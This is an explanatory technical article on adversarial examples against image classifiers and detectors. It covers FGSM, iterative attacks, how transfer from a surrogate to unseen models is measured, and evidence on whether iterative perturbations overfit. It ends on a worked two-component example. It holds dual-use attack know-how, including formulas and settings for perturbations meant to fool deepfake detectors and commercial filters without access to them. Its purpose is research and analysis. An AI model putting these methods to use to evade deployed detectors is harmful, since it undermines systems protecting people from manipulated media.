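# Why iterative adversarial attacks overfit to one detector and transfer poorly, and the remedies tried

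## Adversarial examples, surrogates and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Attackers compute it from the inner workings of one model, but the altered image sometimes fools other models too, including ones the attacker never had access to. Researchers call this transfer. Iterative attacks, which adjust the image in many small steps, almost always fool the model they were computed on but fail much more often on other models. The usual explanation is that the alteration has overfitted to the first model.

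### The attacker's problem

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each label in a fixed list. The image is a list of brightness values between 0 and 255. An image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, a common size in this field, has 268,203 of them. The *loss* $L(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on $x$ when the true label is $y$. Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that $f$ gives to $y$. It is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it.

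The change is the *perturbation* $\delta$, a list of the same length as the image, which the attacker adds to it. With no limit on $\delta$ the attacker could simply paint a different picture, so a *budget* $\epsilon$ caps the change to every single value:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The most common budget is 16 brightness levels out of 255. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio kept most of their experiments at or below this budget because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

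To solve the problem, the attacker uses the *input gradient*, $\nabla_x L$. For each brightness value, it gives the rate at which the loss changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all 268,203 rates, but this requires the network's parameters.

### One step or many

The simplest attack computes the gradient once and spends the whole budget at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

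$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)).$$

The sign operation replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 and discards its size. This is the best possible step if the loss is a linear function of the image. The gain in loss is then the sum of the products $g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to that value. Each product is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and is as large as the budget $\epsilon$ permits. The total gain is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the gradient entries and $n$ is how many there are. With $n$ above a quarter of a million, individually negligible changes add up to a large increase in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial examples exist.

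A neural network's loss is only roughly a straight line, and only near $x$. Sixteen brightness levels away, the gradient at many pixels may have a different sign. FGSM is therefore cheap but, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes, it underestimates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. Kurakin and colleagues proposed the obvious repair, which is to take small steps of size $\alpha$ and recompute the gradient after each:

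$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\,\}.$$

The basic iterative method is also called I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. It clips any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value and keeps every value between 0 and 255.

In this example, one pixel value starts at 100, with a budget of 16 and a step of 10. The permitted range is therefore 84 to 116. The step is larger than usual so that the limit takes effect within three steps, and the gradients are invented.

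| Step | Value before | Gradient here | After adding 10 × sign | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +0.003 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | +0.0004 | 120 | 116 |
| 3 | 116 | −0.002 | 106 | 106 |

In the second step, the gradient is much weaker than in the first, but the update is still the full 10 before clipping shortens it. In the third, the gradient has changed sign because all the other values in the image have also changed, so the pixel moves back. FGSM would have used only the first gradient and set the pixel to 116. The iterative attack ends at 106, a value that depends on the detailed shape of this one model's loss along the whole path.

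Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the same procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method of constrained optimisation. Their version starts from a random point within the budget, and they ran it from 100,000 such points for each of several handwritten digits and small photographs. For each image, the final losses were almost identical, but the perturbed images were about as far apart as random points within the budget. A great many different perturbations are therefore nearly equally strong against the known model. Because the attacker's objective includes only that model, it doesn't favour the perturbations that would also work on others.

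Attacks differ in how many steps they take. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step, and took 20 steps at a budget of 16 levels. More recent work usually takes ten steps of 1.6 levels, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) do in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, which benchmarks over a hundred attacks.

The attacks described so far are *untargeted*, meaning they accept any wrong label. A *targeted* attack must produce one chosen wrong label, so it lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the experiments, has 1,000 labels, and an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the label the model rated least likely. Targeted attacks are harder, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues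 runs them for 300 steps, compared with ten for untargeted attacks.

### Attacking a model without access to it

An attacker who has the model's parameters can run these formulas directly, which is called a *white-box* attack. Most real targets, such as commercial image filters and face-recognition services, return an answer but keep their parameters private, so the attacker cannot compute the gradient. One alternative is to query the system and infer from its scores or labels which changes help, but this takes many queries, which the owner may charge for, limit or notice.

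The alternative needs no contact with the target while the attacker prepares the image. The attacker computes the perturbation on a *surrogate*, a model whose gradients are available, and sends the result to the *unseen model* in the hope that it transfers. Kurakin and colleagues gave a small demonstration with printed adversarial images, which they had built without access to the model in a phone's image-recognition app. When they pointed the app at the printouts, it misclassified a washing machine that it had labelled correctly from the clean printout.

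*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and was the first to show that such examples can transfer between networks. The attack searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a wrong label, with no fixed limit on its size. To test transfer, the team split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B had different shapes and were trained on the first half, while network C had the same shape as A and was trained on the second. Perturbations computed for A fooled A every time, B 26.2% of the time and C 5.9% of the time. Random noise of about the same strength caused errors 2 to 3% of the time. When the team enlarged the perturbations by more than half, they fooled B 98% of the time and C 43% of the time, while noise of the new strength still caused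 errors less than 3% of the time.

Szegedy and colleagues called their adversarial examples "somewhat universal" and argued that overfitting to one model could not fully explain them. Transfer was far above chance but well short of complete, and it was very sensitive to the size of the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early explanation of transfer. They argued that networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, and that a perturbation only has to point roughly along a second model's gradient to raise that model's loss too.

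### Two ways to count

Suppose an attacker uses a surrogate to perturb 1,000 images, then sends them all to an unseen model. *White-box success* is the share of the 1,000 that the surrogate misclassifies. *Transfer success*, the measure Wang and colleagues use, is the share of the same 1,000 that the unseen model misclassifies. The *transfer rate* covers only the images that fooled the surrogate and is the share of those that also fool the unseen model.

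Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report both and tie each to a kind of attacker. The transfer rate describes someone who checks images on the surrogate and sends only those that worked there. Transfer success describes someone who alters every image available to cause as many errors as possible. The two can rank attacks in opposite orders, as in this invented case, where both models classify all the clean images correctly:

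| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fool the surrogate | 500 | 1,000 |
| Fool the surrogate and the unseen model | 300 | 400 |
| Fool only the unseen model | 20 | 0 |
| White-box success | 50% | 100% |
| Transfer success | 32% | 40% |
| Transfer rate | 60% | 40% |

Attack B fools the unseen model more often, but attack A has the higher transfer rate. Part of A's advantage may be an artefact of which images each rate includes. A weak attack like A fools the surrogate mainly on images that are easy to make a model misclassify, and the unseen model may well be easy to fool on those images too. B's rate also includes harder images. A strong attack's low transfer rate is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that its perturbations transfer worse. Testing that would require comparing the two attacks on the same images.

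Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between two copies of the Inception v3 classifier that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. FGSM had a transfer rate of 56%, against 46% for the basic iterative method, but the two attacks caused errors on nearly the same share of all attacked images (52% against 51%).

A count over all images can also include, as successes, images that the model misclassifies even when clean. For the same pair of models, the iterative attack towards the least likely label had a transfer rate of 13% but an error rate of 32%. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet images, and 13% of the remaining 78% adds roughly 10 points, so the gap between the two rates comes almost entirely from clean errors. Many later studies avoid the problem by starting from images that the models classify correctly. *TREND* (2020)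 proposes a ratio instead of raw counts of transferred images, because those counts depend on the clean accuracy of both models. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) argues for a measure that separates the surrogate's quality from the target's fragility, because any surrogate looks good against a fragile target.

A metric's name is little help in telling which denominator a paper uses, so anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check each paper's definition first. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" as the transfer rate in its section on evaluation, but as a share of all images in its list of terms. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the term for the share of all adversarial examples created.

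### From classifiers to detectors

Most of the controlled evidence on transfer comes from image classifiers, but many of the systems people would want to attack or protect are detectors. The word "detector" covers two different things. One is a deepfake detector, which decides whether a picture or video is authentic or manipulated. It is in effect an image classifier with two labels, so the formulas above apply without change, and targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong answer. Researchers mostly care about one direction of error. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts a success when a manipulated image passes as authentic. It calculates the success rate only over manipulated images that the target detector caught before the attack, so its denominator differs from those above.

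An object detector finds the things in a scene, such as cars or pedestrians, and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each. Like a classifier, it is a neural network with a loss and an input gradient. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the sign-and-clip formula unchanged, with 20 steps of 10 brightness levels, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists transfer from classifiers to object detectors among the usual tests of an attack. If perturbations overfit to one classifier, there is good reason to expect them to overfit to one object detector too. Success rates measured on classifiers are a weaker guide to success on detectors, because one image can produce many candidate boxes, and an attack that corrupts the label on one may leave another box on the same car intact.

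## The gap between success on the surrogate and success elsewhere

### Four Inception networks in 2016

The figures for two copies of Inception v3 came from a larger experiment, in which Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by up to 16 brightness levels each and tested every pairing of four networks. The other two networks were an Inception v3 with a different activation function (the simple non-linear operation after each layer) and the newer Inception v4. Between the two copies, FGSM's transfer rate was ten points higher than the basic iterative method's, but the error rate it caused over all images was only one point higher. From that pair alone, it is hard to say whether the iterative attack transfers worse.

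*Top-1 error*, the usual measure, counts a mistake whenever the model's first choice is wrong. *Top-5 error* is stricter about what counts as a mistake: the correct label must be missing from the model's five highest-ranked labels. The table averages Kurakin and colleagues' unfiltered results over the four surrogates and over the twelve pairs of surrogate and unseen model.

| Attack | Top-1 error, surrogate | Top-1 error, unseen models | Top-5 error, surrogate | Top-5 error, unseen models |
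|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 51% | 47% | 26% |
| Basic iterative | 76% | 46% | 74% | 17% |
| Iterative, least likely label | over 99% | 31% | 96% | 11% |
| None (clean images, Inception v3) | 22% | 22% | 6% | 6% |

The iterative attack is stronger than FGSM on the surrogate but weaker on other models. The top-1 figures understate this because errors on clean images make up nearly half of each untargeted attack's apparent success on unseen models. In the top-5 figures, subtracting the clean error of about 6% leaves roughly 20 points of damage for FGSM and 11 for the basic iterative method, even though the iterative method did far more damage on the surrogate. The attack towards the least likely label adds about 90 points of error on the surrogate and 5 on the other models.

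Transfer also fell when the unseen model differed more from the surrogate. When adversarial examples made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4 instead of a second copy of v3, the transfer rate dropped from 56% to 47% for FGSM, from 46% to 33% for the basic iterative method and from 13% to 9% for the least-likely-label attack.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against a model the attacker cannot access. They suggested, as one possible explanation, that "iterative methods tend to overfit to specific network parameters", but said they had not studied this further.

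### The same comparison in 2026

Kurakin and colleagues' networks were all closely related. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 covers a much wider range. It computes perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet-style images on a single surrogate, ResNet-50, with a budget of 16 levels, and tests them on twelve other models and defences.

Three of the twelve, like the surrogate, are convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. Four are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The other five are defences. One is a model trained on adversarial examples, and another, randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. The remaining three (HGD, NRP and DiffPure) try to remove the perturbation before classification.

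| Model | Kind | FGSM | I-FGSM, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | convolutional | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception v3 | convolutional | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | transformer | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| PiT | transformer | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| Visformer | transformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| Swin | transformer | 19.4% | 15.7% |
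| Adversarial training | defence | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| HGD | defence | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | defence | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| NRP | defence | 53.1% | 42.3% |
| DiffPure | defence | 15.8% | 8.7% |

I-FGSM has twice FGSM's success rate on the surrogate but a lower rate on each of the other twelve models. The average that Wang and colleagues report for each attack understates this gap in transfer because it includes the surrogate. FGSM leads by 30.3% to 27.7% on that average, and by 28.7% to 21.7% when the surrogate is excluded.

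FGSM's lead is largest on the other convolutional networks, where it averages 45% and I-FGSM averages 29%. Both attacks do badly on the transformers, at 16% and 12%. The near-tie on the adversarially trained model is probably weak evidence about either attack. Most of the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, including some that transfer far better elsewhere, score between 39% and 44% on that model, so much of each score probably comes from images that the model misclassifies even without an attack.

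FGSM also fools VGG-16 more often than it fools ResNet-50, the network whose gradient it used. A single step of 16 levels is a crude attack even on the surrogate. VGG-16 may also be the more fragile network, and any transfer rate depends partly on how fragile the target is.

Wang and colleagues write that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate. Their results establish the gap across many models, but comparing these two attacks doesn't test that explanation against another. A perturbation could do well on ResNet-50 and badly on ViT for reasons that have little to do with taking too many steps.

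### What happens as the steps increase

If extra steps fit the perturbation to the surrogate, transfer should fall as an attacker adds them. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 with one to five steps and tested the results on three other convolutional networks and two transformers. The success rate on the surrogate reached 100% after two steps, but perturbations from four or five steps transferred worse than those from a single step.

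*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) had found the same trend with Inception v3 as the surrogate. I-FGSM's success on unseen models gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten. The paper presented this as proof that iterative attacks overfit, a much stronger claim than Kurakin and colleagues had made a year earlier. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that I-FGSM also transferred less well with more steps when attacking models that take both sound and video, so the decline is not limited to photographs.

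Other experiments found the opposite. *LGV* (2022) ran I-FGSM for longer on a single ordinary network and found that transfer peaked at around 50 steps for every target. When the surrogate was a set of networks collected during extra training, 50 steps was still about the best against ResNet-family targets, but success against two Inception networks was already falling by then. The best number of steps therefore depends on both the surrogate and the target.

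Attacks that modify the gradient respond differently to more steps. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested an attack that carries over gradients from earlier steps and randomly transforms the image before computing each new gradient. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised its success on undefended models by an average of 6.9%, but on defended models its success rose and then fell. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that three attacks that accumulate gradients gained nothing from more iterations and that the number of iterations had to be tuned carefully.

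Step size is one possible reason for the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues divided the budget by the number of steps, so each of five steps moved a pixel by only 3.2 levels. A pixel then reaches the full 16 levels only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign reverses in one of the five steps, the pixel ends 9.6 levels from where it started. With two steps of 8 levels, a pixel whose gradient changes sign returns to its original value. FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full 16 levels. Adding steps under this rule therefore makes the attack follow the surrogate's loss more closely, but it also makes the perturbation smaller. With a fixed step size, extra steps could still move a pixel the full 16 levels after a reversal.

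Zhang and colleagues instead proposed that gradient directions computed close to the clean image transfer better than those computed further away, because an image that has already changed a lot is unlike anything in the models' training data, and different models respond to it differently. To test this, they made the early steps larger and the later ones smaller, using four different schedules. Transfer improved by about 2.7 to 3 points on average but stayed below that of FGSM and of I-FGSM with only a few steps. They attributed the shortfall to the last steps being too small to matter. The result modestly supports their idea but doesn't rule out the size of the perturbation as a cause, since smaller later steps are also less able to cancel large early ones.

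### Comparing perturbations of the same size

Perturbation size considerably affects transfer. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit from 8 to 16 levels, the number of images that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1% for every attack they tried, while the number that also fooled the second model rose by more than 20%. A fair comparison of one-step and iterative attacks should therefore match the actual size of the perturbations, because attacks with the same limit can still change images by different amounts.

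In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared an iterative attack with a single-step one on 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) all classified correctly. The iterative attack ran 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method, with no cap on the change to individual pixels. The single-step attack moved the image along the gradient itself instead of along its signs. They tuned both attacks so that the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change per value) was about 23 levels.

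The iterative attack fooled its surrogate every time, and the single-step attack did so about 97% of the time. Averaged over the twenty pairs of surrogate and unseen model, transfer success was 80% for the iterative attack and 82% for the single-step attack. Most of that difference came from one surrogate, GoogLeNet. With only 100 images, a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that either attack transfers better.

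The disadvantage of iterating almost disappeared when the perturbations were equal in size. But the result doesn't carry over directly to the benchmark, because these perturbations were considerably larger than usual. Under a cap of 16 levels, the root-mean-square change cannot exceed 16, and a strong enough perturbation will fool most models however the attacker computes it. Liu and colleagues also produced iterative perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2, which fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

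Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argued that one attack may look more transferable than another merely because it changes the image more. They therefore ran each attack at high strength, with FGSM moving pixels by 100 levels at once and I-FGSM taking 100 steps of one level. They then clipped all the images to the same distance from the originals and rounded the pixels to whole numbers. On about 500 photographs that five networks classified with high confidence, I-FGSM did not clearly trail FGSM. The averages printed with their sample images were 48% for I-FGSM and 49% for FGSM when clipped to 10 levels, and 70% and 63% when clipped to 20.

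Those averages include the surrogate, which inflates I-FGSM's results, and an attacker with a budget of 20 would not normally compute a perturbation five times as large and then shrink it. Even so, both studies suggest that the gap in the benchmark comes partly from how researchers usually run iterative attacks, with small steps that add up to exactly the budget.

### Why targeted attacks transfer worst

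The gap is much larger for targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues hand-picked a target label far in meaning from the correct one for each of their 100 photographs, then ran the same 100-step optimisation. The surrogate gave the target label every time, while the other four networks gave it between 0% and 4% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Untargeted perturbations of about the same size, made with the same method, had fooled other networks between 61% and 95% of the time.

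Larger perturbations did not help the target label transfer. Even when Liu and colleagues accepted the target label anywhere in a network's top five predictions, the best pair of networks reached only 10%. Random noise never produced the target label.

Targeted attacks transfer worse than untargeted ones partly because they need the surrogate and the unseen model to make the same mistake, while an untargeted attack succeeds even if their mistakes differ. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because the least-likely-label attack of Kurakin and colleagues also transferred badly when they counted any error on the unseen model as a success. Pushing an input hard towards a distant label on one network seems to do little to make another network misclassify it.

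To look for a geometric explanation, Liu and colleagues first compared the five networks' input gradients on the same images and found them almost perpendicular. This goes against the early explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, which relied on similarity between networks. Liu and colleagues noted that the earlier evidence came from small datasets and did not hold for their ImageNet models.

If the gradients hardly agree, something else must explain why untargeted attacks transfer. Liu and colleagues took one photograph of an anemone fish and shifted it along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it. Each combination of the two shifts gives a slightly different image, which can be plotted as a point on a plane with the original photograph at the centre. They then recorded the label each network gave at each point.

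On this map, the region where a network still recognised the fish had nearly the same outline for all five networks. A perturbation that leaves the region on one network is therefore likely to leave it on the others too, which is enough for an untargeted attack. Further out, the networks gave different wrong labels, and even the three ResNets' labels differed. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere on the map, so no point on it would work for a targeted attack aimed at any of the others. Liu and colleagues suggested that this partly explains why single-step attacks, which can only move along one line, rarely reach a chosen label even on the surrogate.

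VGG-16 also had a small hole, absent from the other networks, inside the region where it recognised the fish. A very small change could move the image into this hole and fool VGG-16 but none of the others, which may help explain why the smallest perturbations transfer so poorly. This is the study's clearest example of a weakness specific to one model, though it comes from one photograph and one two-dimensional slice of a space with many thousands of dimensions.

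Liu and colleagues also computed a targeted perturbation on four of the networks together and mapped where each of the five networks gave the target label. The regions lined up well for the four networks used in the attack. The fifth, a ResNet-101, had a much smaller region in about the same place. An unseen model may therefore have a region for the target label nearby, but a perturbation computed on one surrogate is unlikely to land inside it.

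*Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, 2020) traced part of the difficulty of transferring targeted attacks to gradients that shrink as the attack proceeds, which makes successive updates too alike. Targeted attacks also often need far more steps than untargeted ones.

Targeted transfer has improved unevenly since 2016. Wang and colleagues benchmarked SU, a targeted attack that optimises the perturbation on both the whole image and a random crop. It produced the target label 100% of the time on ResNet-50, 6.2% on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. They also ran L2T with target labels, although it was designed for untargeted attacks. L2T searches for the best combination of image transformations at each step, and it reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, but no more than 2.9% against four of the five defences.

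## What it means for a perturbation to overfit

Kurakin and colleagues borrowed the word "overfitting" from model training. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while its results on new data stall or get worse. Papers on transfer often use the word more loosely, for any perturbation that works on the surrogate and fails elsewhere. Testing whether overfitting explains poor transfer requires a stricter definition.

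### What the attacker wants and what the attack computes

The attacker doesn't know which model will classify the image. Let $P$ be the distribution of models that might be in use, with likelier models weighted more heavily. The ideal perturbation has the highest loss averaged over $P$:

$$J_P(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P}\,[\,L(f(x+\delta),\, y)\,].$$

Nobody can compute this average, because it includes models the attacker has never seen. The attack instead maximises the loss on the surrogate $f_s$, a single model from $P$:

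$$J_s(\delta) = L(f_s(x+\delta),\, y).$$

A perturbation overfits between one step and a later one if $J_s$ rises while $J_P$ stays level or falls.

Overfitting is a change over the course of an attack, so a single low transfer figure cannot establish it. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on models whose parameters are private, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) say that a transfer attack's success depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target and how good the attack is at finding perturbations that generalise. If the two models have little in common, transfer will be low from the first step to the last, even without overfitting. A wide gap in loss between the surrogate and other models is not enough to establish overfitting either, because extra steps still help the attacker as long as the loss on unseen models is rising, however slowly.

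The definition also uses loss instead of success rate, because the loss on the surrogate can keep rising after the surrogate misclassifies every image and the success rate has reached 100%. On unseen models it makes sense to check both measures, because a perturbation can raise the average loss just by making models it already fools more confident in their mistake.

### The analogy with training

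Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) compared an attack to ordinary training in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. They matched the adversarial example to the parameters, the surrogate to the training data and the unseen models to the test data. The table adds the loss, the number of steps and the budget.

| Training a model | Computing a perturbation |
|---|---|
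| Parameters | Perturbation |
| Training data | Surrogate |
| Test data | Unseen models |
| Falling training loss | Rising loss on the surrogate |
| Training time | Number of steps |
| Limits on the parameters | Budget |

Lin and colleagues used the analogy to look for remedies. If transfer is a form of generalisation, whatever helps a model generalise, such as a better optimiser or more training data, should have a counterpart that helps a perturbation transfer, with more models taking the place of more data.

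The same paper also gives a different diagnosis, that I-FGSM usually "falls into poor local maxima". If "poor" means that the loss on the surrogate is low, this is *under*fitting, and maximising that loss more thoroughly should improve transfer. The experiments by Mądry and colleagues make that reading doubtful, at least for the small images they used, because their many restarts all ended at almost the same loss. "Poor" could instead mean that the maxima don't carry over to other models, which is overfitting.

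The analogy is loose, most obviously because the training set usually contains only one item, the network under attack. Fitting 268,203 free values to a single observation would normally generalise very poorly, yet perturbations do transfer to some extent. A likely reason is that a network contains much more information than one photograph. Its weights summarise more than a million training images, so its gradient contains information about patterns that any other good classifier would also have to learn.

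The second problem is the distribution $P$. Learning theory usually assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, but people who design architectures copy one another's ideas, and nobody knows how likely a given commercial system is to run a particular architecture. Researchers have responded by choosing populations they can define. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) used 102 classifiers with the same architecture and training data, differing only in their random initial weights. Two were surrogates and 100 were targets, so the experiment could check how far the outcome depended on which surrogate the attacker had. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Gubri, Cordy and colleagues treated uncertainty about the unknown model as uncertainty about its weights. They drew surrogates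 approximately from the probability distribution over a network's weights given its training data. Both approaches make the average $J_P$ well defined, but for a narrower set of models than an attacker is likely to face.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* uses a weaker comparison, to *domain generalisation*, where a model trained on one kind of data (such as photographs) has to work on a kind it never saw in training (such as sketches). This is probably closer to the case where an attack is built on a convolutional network and used against a transformer. It also gives the attacker less to rely on, since the test domain may not resemble the training domain.

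### The argument, premise by premise

As an explanation of poor transfer, overfitting rests on three premises:

1. Many different perturbations within the budget fool the surrogate.
2. Some of them work through features that other models also use, and others work through peculiarities of the surrogate.
3. As an iterative attack takes more steps, it relies more on the peculiarities.

If all three hold, the loss on the surrogate keeps rising while transfer stalls or falls.

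Testing the claim that many perturbations work requires finding perturbations that differ widely but are about equally strong. Mądry and colleagues found such perturbations using restarts, and the claim is hardly disputed.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes a kind of feature that classifiers can share, the *non-robust feature*. This is a pattern that helps predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Such patterns belong to the data, so classifiers trained on separate samples of the data are likely to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses them should fool all of those classifiers.

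The evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers perturb training images towards a wrong label, relabel each image with that label, and train a new network on the result. Nearly every image now looks mislabelled to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network would learn nothing useful about ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the wrong labels were random, the new network classified 62% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

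The peculiarities of a single network are also easy to demonstrate with an attack designed to exploit them. Crawford and colleagues changed the attack so that it pushed one network towards a wrong label while keeping separately trained copies at the correct one. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels, the attacked network still gave the chosen wrong label 98.1% of the time. Networks trained on relabelled images of this type reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, which is about chance. The perturbations were also fragile. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, which the attacked network had been trained to ignore, it gave the chosen wrong label for 3.9% of the images and went back to the correct one for 85.7%. Perturbations from the ordinary attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time under the same changes.

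Even models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes two such models, one linear and one quadratic. Each was vulnerable to a small perturbation that had no effect on the other, and fooling both at once required combining the two perturbations.

These experiments show that both kinds of perturbation exist, but not which kind an ordinary iterative attack finds or whether the mix changes as the attack continues. The overfitting explanation depends on both of these points. A direct test would follow the same perturbations through the attack, hold their size constant, and record the loss on the surrogate and on unseen models at each step. The experiments with different numbers of steps come closest, but their results conflict, and in the one by Zhang and colleagues the perturbations became smaller as the steps increased.

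Crawford and colleagues' main experiment counts against the premise about later steps, at least for models of the same architecture. They attacked one ResNet-50 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and passed each successful adversarial example to four copies trained from different random seeds. Their score measures how far the perturbation moved the copies' average output, as a fraction of the usual distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the output barely moved, so the perturbation exploited something specific to the attacked network. A score of 1 means that the perturbation moved the output about as far as replacing the image with one from the other class would.

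| Budget (brightness levels) | Successful perturbations scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

A single network's peculiarities matter a lot at small budgets but hardly at all at a budget of 8 levels, which is half the usual budget in transfer experiments. If long optimisation made attacks rely on these peculiarities, 100 steps should have produced more attacks that did so. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the features that predict the label shape the loss most during training, so the gradient tends to lead towards them.

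This evidence can refute only so much. A score just above 0.10 shows only that the perturbation affected the copies, which may still have given the correct label. Crawford and colleagues also scored finished perturbations, so their figures would not show a gradual drift between the tenth step and the hundredth. More importantly, a feature common to five copies of ResNet-50 may still be peculiar to ResNets. Among the undefended models in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM perturbations made on a ResNet did worst against transformers, and the ResNet-50 scores have no bearing on that gap.

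### An example with two directions

A small invented example shows how the premises can combine to produce overfitting. Suppose that a perturbation has only two components. Component $a$ acts on a feature that both models use, and component $b$ acts on a quirk of the surrogate. The losses are

$$s = a + 0.2b + 1.5b^2 \ \text{ on the surrogate,} \qquad t = a \ \text{ on the unseen model,}$$

and the budget is $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$, a circle of radius 1 around the clean image at $a = b = 0$.

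At the clean image, the gradient of $s$ is $(1,\, 0.2)$. It points mostly along the shared feature, because the quirk's squared term has no slope there. A single step in this direction to the edge of the circle ends at $a \approx 0.98$ and $b \approx 0.20$, where $s \approx 1.08$ and the unseen model's loss, $t \approx 0.98$, is almost at its maximum of 1.

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step, and here the gradient is $(1,\, 0.2 + 3b)$. As $b$ grows, the component towards the quirk grows, while the component towards the shared feature stays at 1. The table shows an attack that moves 0.25 along the gradient at each step and returns to the edge of the circle whenever it goes outside.

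| Steps | $a$ | $b$ | Surrogate loss $s$ | Unseen loss $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 1.57 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1.74 | 0.57 |
| Maximum of $s$ | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.86 | 0.31 |

Both losses rise for the first four steps. The attack then runs out of budget, and from the fifth step on it can raise the surrogate's loss only by reducing $a$ to increase $b$, which is overfitting as defined above. If each model made a mistake once its loss passed 0.9, the single large step would fool both models. The iterative attack would fool only the surrogate, from the fourth step on.

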